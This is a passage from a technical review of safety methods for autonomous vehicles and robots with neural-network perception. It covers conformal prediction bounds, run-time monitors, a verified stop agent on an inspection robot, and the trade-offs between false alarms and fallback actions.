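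Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply such contracts in reverse during operation. Given a perception output, their software estimates the set of states that could have produced it, which amounts to a belief in the possible-worlds sense. The car then acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were the real one. They tested this on a simulated car following another vehicle, with three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the neural networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average.

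In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the estimated set. The safety theorem assumes that the set contains the true state, but on test data it did so 91.2% of the time.

Conformal prediction bounds the perception error with a stated probability. For example, an engineer records the largest perception error in each of 99 trial runs and sorts these errors by size. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 95%.

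*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) refines this by calculating a separate bound for each region of the state space. A small racing car, for example, makes its largest errors near a corner, so a single bound that covered them would be looser than necessary on the rest of the track. The method then computes every position the car could reach if its errors stay within these regional bounds.

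The target was 95% coverage, meaning that the errors stay within the bounds throughout 95% of runs, and each case was tested on 2,000 new simulated runs. Coverage was 94.7% to 96.1% for a car that climbs a hill using camera images, and 96.6% to 97.7% for the racing car, which uses lidar. Figures just below 95% are within the variation expected from 2,000 runs. For most ways of dividing the track, the racing car's computed positions stayed more than 20 centimetres from the walls.

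These figures depend on the new runs being exchangeable with the trial runs, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. The vehicle must also use the same controller, because a new one would take it to different places and change its errors. The hill-climbing test used blurred images unlike those in the network's training data, but the trial runs had the same blur. The guarantee would not hold in fog if the trial runs had none.

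The confidence level is also low for a road vehicle. With *N* trial runs, the method cannot give a finite bound whose chance of failure is below 1 in *N* + 1. A target of one failure in a million runs would need at least 999,999 trial runs, all under the right conditions.

A run-time monitor can test some of these conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

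- One checks that the aircraft is in the conditions the system was designed for, such as within three nautical miles of the runway.
- One looks for images unlike the training data, for example in brightness.
- One looks for signs of error inside the network or in its output.

The first kind checks whether the aircraft is still in the conditions assumed at design time. If it uses only position and attitude, it cannot detect fog in the image, so the other two kinds must detect it.

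### A separate safety system

Another approach is to leave the main software unverified and add a small, verified program that can override it. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Standard packages from ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, plan the route and steer the robot. A separate BDI agent has one plan, to stop the robot when lidar shows an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A third program passes on the steering software's speed commands, or sends zero speed if the agent has signalled a stop.

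The model checker AJPF confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The requirement was to stop immediately, which AJPF could not check because it has no clock. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it sends the command to stop, so the property does not depend on whether the wheels stop turning. The published code for AJPF's simulated environment generates the belief "stopped" at random but never "too close". If that is the complete environment, the agent never met an obstacle during the check, so the property is trivially true. A second tool, Dafny, proved that a model of the override program always replaces speed commands with zero after a stop request.

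The physical tests are more informative. In the laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the 5-centimetre limit. In simulation, the agent had to intervene repeatedly, even after they had adjusted the route planner to keep away from obstacles, so the agent is useful. But it shares its lidar and computer with the software it supervises, so a faulty lidar could give both of them wrong data. The limit also takes no account of speed, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second.

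### Giving up energy-saving control

*Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC* (Saad Saoud and Ayyash, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a car's beliefs still agree with outside evidence. The electric car receives the timing of a traffic light and adjusts its speed to arrive on green, which saves energy. The monitor compares the car's estimate of its own position with satellite positioning and lidar, then adds penalties for a conflict over the signal timing or a hazard such as a braking car ahead. The total, *r*, is in metres, and the trust score is *e* to the power of −*r*/15. When the score falls below 0.45, at an *r* of about 12 metres, the car abandons energy-saving control and brakes.

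| Simulated scenario | Braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Never | Passes the light |
| Noisy satellite positioning | Never | Passes the light |
| No satellite positioning | Never | Passes the light |
| Signal timing differs from the message | 12.3 s | Stops 15 m before the line |
| Car ahead brakes | 10.2 s | Stops 33 m before the line |
| Emergency vehicle has priority | 8.2 s | Stops 50 m before the line |
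| Position sources disagree | 8.3 s | Stops 49 m before the line |

The car tolerated the two milder faults and stopped for the other four. Seven constructed scenarios are enough to show that the switching logic works, but not to estimate how often it would fail on a road. The safety argument also assumes that the measured disagreement is never smaller than the real error, which would not hold if sensors shared a fault. By Saad Saoud and Ayyash's formula, a threshold of 0.45 is high enough only while the car has at least 12 metres to spare beyond its stopping distance.

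The threshold could also cause false alarms. In the simulation, the car's position estimate drifts by 0.55 metres per second and nothing corrects it, so it would be wrong by 12 metres after about 22 seconds. The simulated car plans to reach the light in 17 seconds, but on a longer approach it would brake even without a new fault.

### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would stop a car about every 17 minutes. In Mitsch and Platzer's simulations with noisy sensors, the monitor for aircraft collision avoidance missed no violations but raised an alarm on 19% of the steps without a violation, compared with 2% for a train. Waiting for three failed checks in a row would remove many false alarms, but at 20 metres per second the car would travel another 4 metres before it reacted.

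Dario and colleagues therefore assess a monitor by three measures: the share of dangerous cases it rejects, the share of dangerous cases it lets through and the share of safe cases it rejects by mistake. The third measures lost availability, but a false alarm can also be dangerous if the fallback action is dangerous. For example, a car that stops 50 metres before a green light may surprise the driver behind and, in a single lane, block the emergency vehicle it stopped for. Benjumea and colleagues note that their robot could stop beside a hazard. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a different fallback.

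Mitsch and Platzer's guarantees for fallbacks depend on what went wrong. If the monitor catches a bad command before it reaches the motors or control surfaces, a safe command can replace it and the proof still holds. If the world has departed from the model, the monitor can detect this only from the effects. Their theorem then shows that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had acted when the departure began and the world had followed the model from then on. For example, if the brakes turn out to be weaker than modelled, an engineer cannot rely on a fallback that assumes full braking.

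Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction to give a taxiing aircraft a set of possible positions, and permit an action only if it is safe enough in all of them. Sometimes no action qualifies. Earlier methods avoided this by always permitting the safest action available, but that action may still be very dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues suggest handing control to a person when no action is permitted, or treating the lack of a permitted action as an early warning, but neither helps if a collision is a second away.

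The choice of fallback must therefore change during a manoeuvre. The repaired MCAS can simply switch off, because the aircraft can fly without it. Before a turn, a car can wait, so it should make its strictest checks then. Once it is halfway across the oncoming lane, stopping may leave it in another car's path, as happened to the Cruise car in San Francisco. Completing the turn may then be safer, even with a failed sensor.
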